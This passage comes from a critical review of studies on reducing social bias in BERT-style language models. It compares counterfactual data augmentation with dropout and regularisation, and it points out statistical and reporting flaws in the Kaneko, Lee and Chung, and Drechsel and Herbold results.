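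They therefore also scored the examples containing female, male and occupational words separately. The table gives the change in score, in points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The last column averages eight tasks and leaves out WNLI, for reasons explained below.

| Remedy | Test examples | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Similarity (STS-B) | Inference (MNLI) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | All | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
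| | With female words | −3.4 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| | With male words | −2.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| | With occupations | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Dropout | All | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| | With female words | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| | With male words | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| | With occupations | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

CDA lowered performance nearly twice as much on examples with female words as on the whole test set. Dropout lowered performance less than CDA did, whereas in the two pre-training studies it lowered performance more. The stage of training may explain this difference. CDA in fine-tuning alters the task examples, and Kaneko and colleagues attribute the resulting loss to faulty swaps. Fine-tuning also makes only a few passes through the data, which limits the harm that higher dropout can do.

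A further experiment varied the share of examples whose pronouns were swapped before fine-tuning, from none to all. On the three largest tasks, the loss on gendered examples grew as that share rose. On two of those tasks, the overall score rose and fell without a clear trend, so a developer who watched only that score could have missed the damage.

The researchers' selection of examples is doubtful. By their count, 5,371 of the 5,463 examples in one task (98%) contain a male word, which is implausible for ordinary questions and encyclopedia sentences. The search may have counted "he" inside words such as "the", and "her" inside "other". In that case, the "male" group is almost the whole test set, and the "female" group includes many sentences with no female word, which would make CDA's downside look smaller than it is.

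Only six WNLI test examples contain an occupation, so a single changed answer shifts the score by 16.7 points. The published changes of −2.71 and −2.33 points are therefore possible only as averages over dozens of runs. The results also have no margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point on the other tasks may be noise.

### Fine-tuning: Lee and Chung's claim

Lee and Chung make the strongest claim of the four studies, which is that data balancing and regularisation both reduced bias in KcBERT, a Korean model. They fine-tuned it to fill gaps in a data set of 40,429 offensive and ordinary comments from news sites and YouTube.

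To balance the data, they changed the counts of terms for women and men from 281 and 134 to 208 each, the average of the two, and replaced harmful words near "black" with harmless ones. For regularisation, they used a dropout rate of 0.5, five times BERT's default, and an L2 penalty of 0.01. They also describe an equalising penalty on paired group terms, but their table of losses includes no run with it.

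#### The bias scores

| Bias | First score | Second score | Explanation given in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.44 | 0.30 | Data balancing |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.52 | Regularisation |
| Ethnicity | 0.1175 | 0.0395 | Regularisation |

The fall in the gender score is the best evidence for balancing, but it has several weaknesses. If the word counts cover the whole data set, equalising them meant changing about 73 words, fewer than one per 500 comments. Equal counts should also have little effect on the log-probability bias score, the stated measure for gender. A difference of 0.14 could be due to chance, since the test used one sentence template, 55 social positions and one random seed.

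The racial score nearly quadrupled, even though the researchers had replaced the harmful words near "black". At one point in the paper they attribute the increase to regularisation, but they conclude that data balancing alone reduced both gender and racial bias, which is inconsistent with the racial scores.

It is unclear which models the two ethnicity scores belong to. The text presents 0.1175 and 0.0395 as the scores before and after regularisation. The caption says they compare KcBERT with the fine-tuned model, and the abstract also says that ethnic bias was lower in the fine-tuned model than in KcBERT. If the caption is right, ordinary fine-tuning may have caused the whole 66% fall. That would not be surprising, since plain fine-tuning of a Korean BERT cut ethnic bias by 54% in Ahn and Oh's experiments. The same doubt applies to the gender and racial scores.

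#### The losses

| Training | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3068 | 1.7280 |
| Dropout | 1.3137 | 1.7014 |
| L2 penalty | 1.3138 | 1.7015 |
| Both | 1.3136 | 1.7013 |

A regulariser that reduces overfitting should produce this pattern of slightly higher training loss and lower validation loss. The improvement is small, raising the typical probability of the correct word from 17.8% to 18.2%. As explained earlier, a lower validation loss is also not evidence of less bias.

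The three regularised runs, which used dropout, an L2 penalty or both, gave suspiciously similar losses, within 0.0002 of each other. Switching off half of the network's units is a drastic change, while an L2 penalty of 0.01 is a mild one. The researchers trained with AdamW, so the penalty was probably weight decay. At their learning rate of 0.00001, with about 1,140 steps in each pass through the data, it would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1% in ten passes.

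The new settings may never have taken effect, leaving all three runs nearly the same. Some other difference, such as the length of training, would then explain the gap between them and the plain run. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but they don't support the idea that dropout and L2 each contributed.

The text has further inconsistencies:

- It gives the length of training as 10 passes through the data in one place and 47 in another.
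- It puts the drop in validation loss at about 0.014, but the table shows 0.027.
- The abstract reports a fall in training loss, but the table shows a rise.
- It announces one bias score for race and then reports another.
- It gives the word for "woman" a weight of 0.0047 in the text and 0.0393 in the table of common words.

The remedies may have worked despite these errors, but the study can't show that balancing reduced gender bias in this model, and its evidence for regularisation is even weaker. A convincing repeat would need to train four versions of the model (plain, balanced, regularised, and both balanced and regularised) with several seeds each, and report all three bias scores for each version.

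### Newer comparisons

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, published the most recent comparison that includes both balancing and dropout. They tested their own method, which uses a model's gradients to learn how to change its weights, against a range of alternatives. They ranked every method on StereoSet and SEAT and averaged the ranks across models, so a higher number means less measured bias. The last two columns show the change in points from the original models, with a range where CDA for gender, race and religion gave different results.

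| Model | Gender rank | Race rank | Religion rank | Language modelling score | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.33 | | |
| CDA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | −1.6 to +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.7 |
| Dropout | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.54 | −2.1 | −3.1 |

CDA ranked higher for gender and slightly higher for religion, and dropout ranked higher for race. Ranks don't show how large a reduction was, and Drechsel and Herbold found no statistically significant improvement for race or religion from either method. The results on later tasks are clearer. Dropout again did more damage than CDA, which agrees with Meade and colleagues' results.

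For gender, both CDA and dropout ranked higher when combined with INLP, a method that removes gender information from a model's representations after training. CDA with INLP scored 0.75 and dropout with INLP scored 0.71, compared with 0.67 for INLP alone.

Drechsel and Herbold included two Llama models with about 3 billion weights, but they ran CDA and dropout only on the five older and smaller models. I found no direct comparison of the two methods on a model with billions of weights, though one may exist. Görge and colleagues tested balanced data on models of up to 8 billion weights, but with dropout switched off, so their experiments don't compare the two methods.
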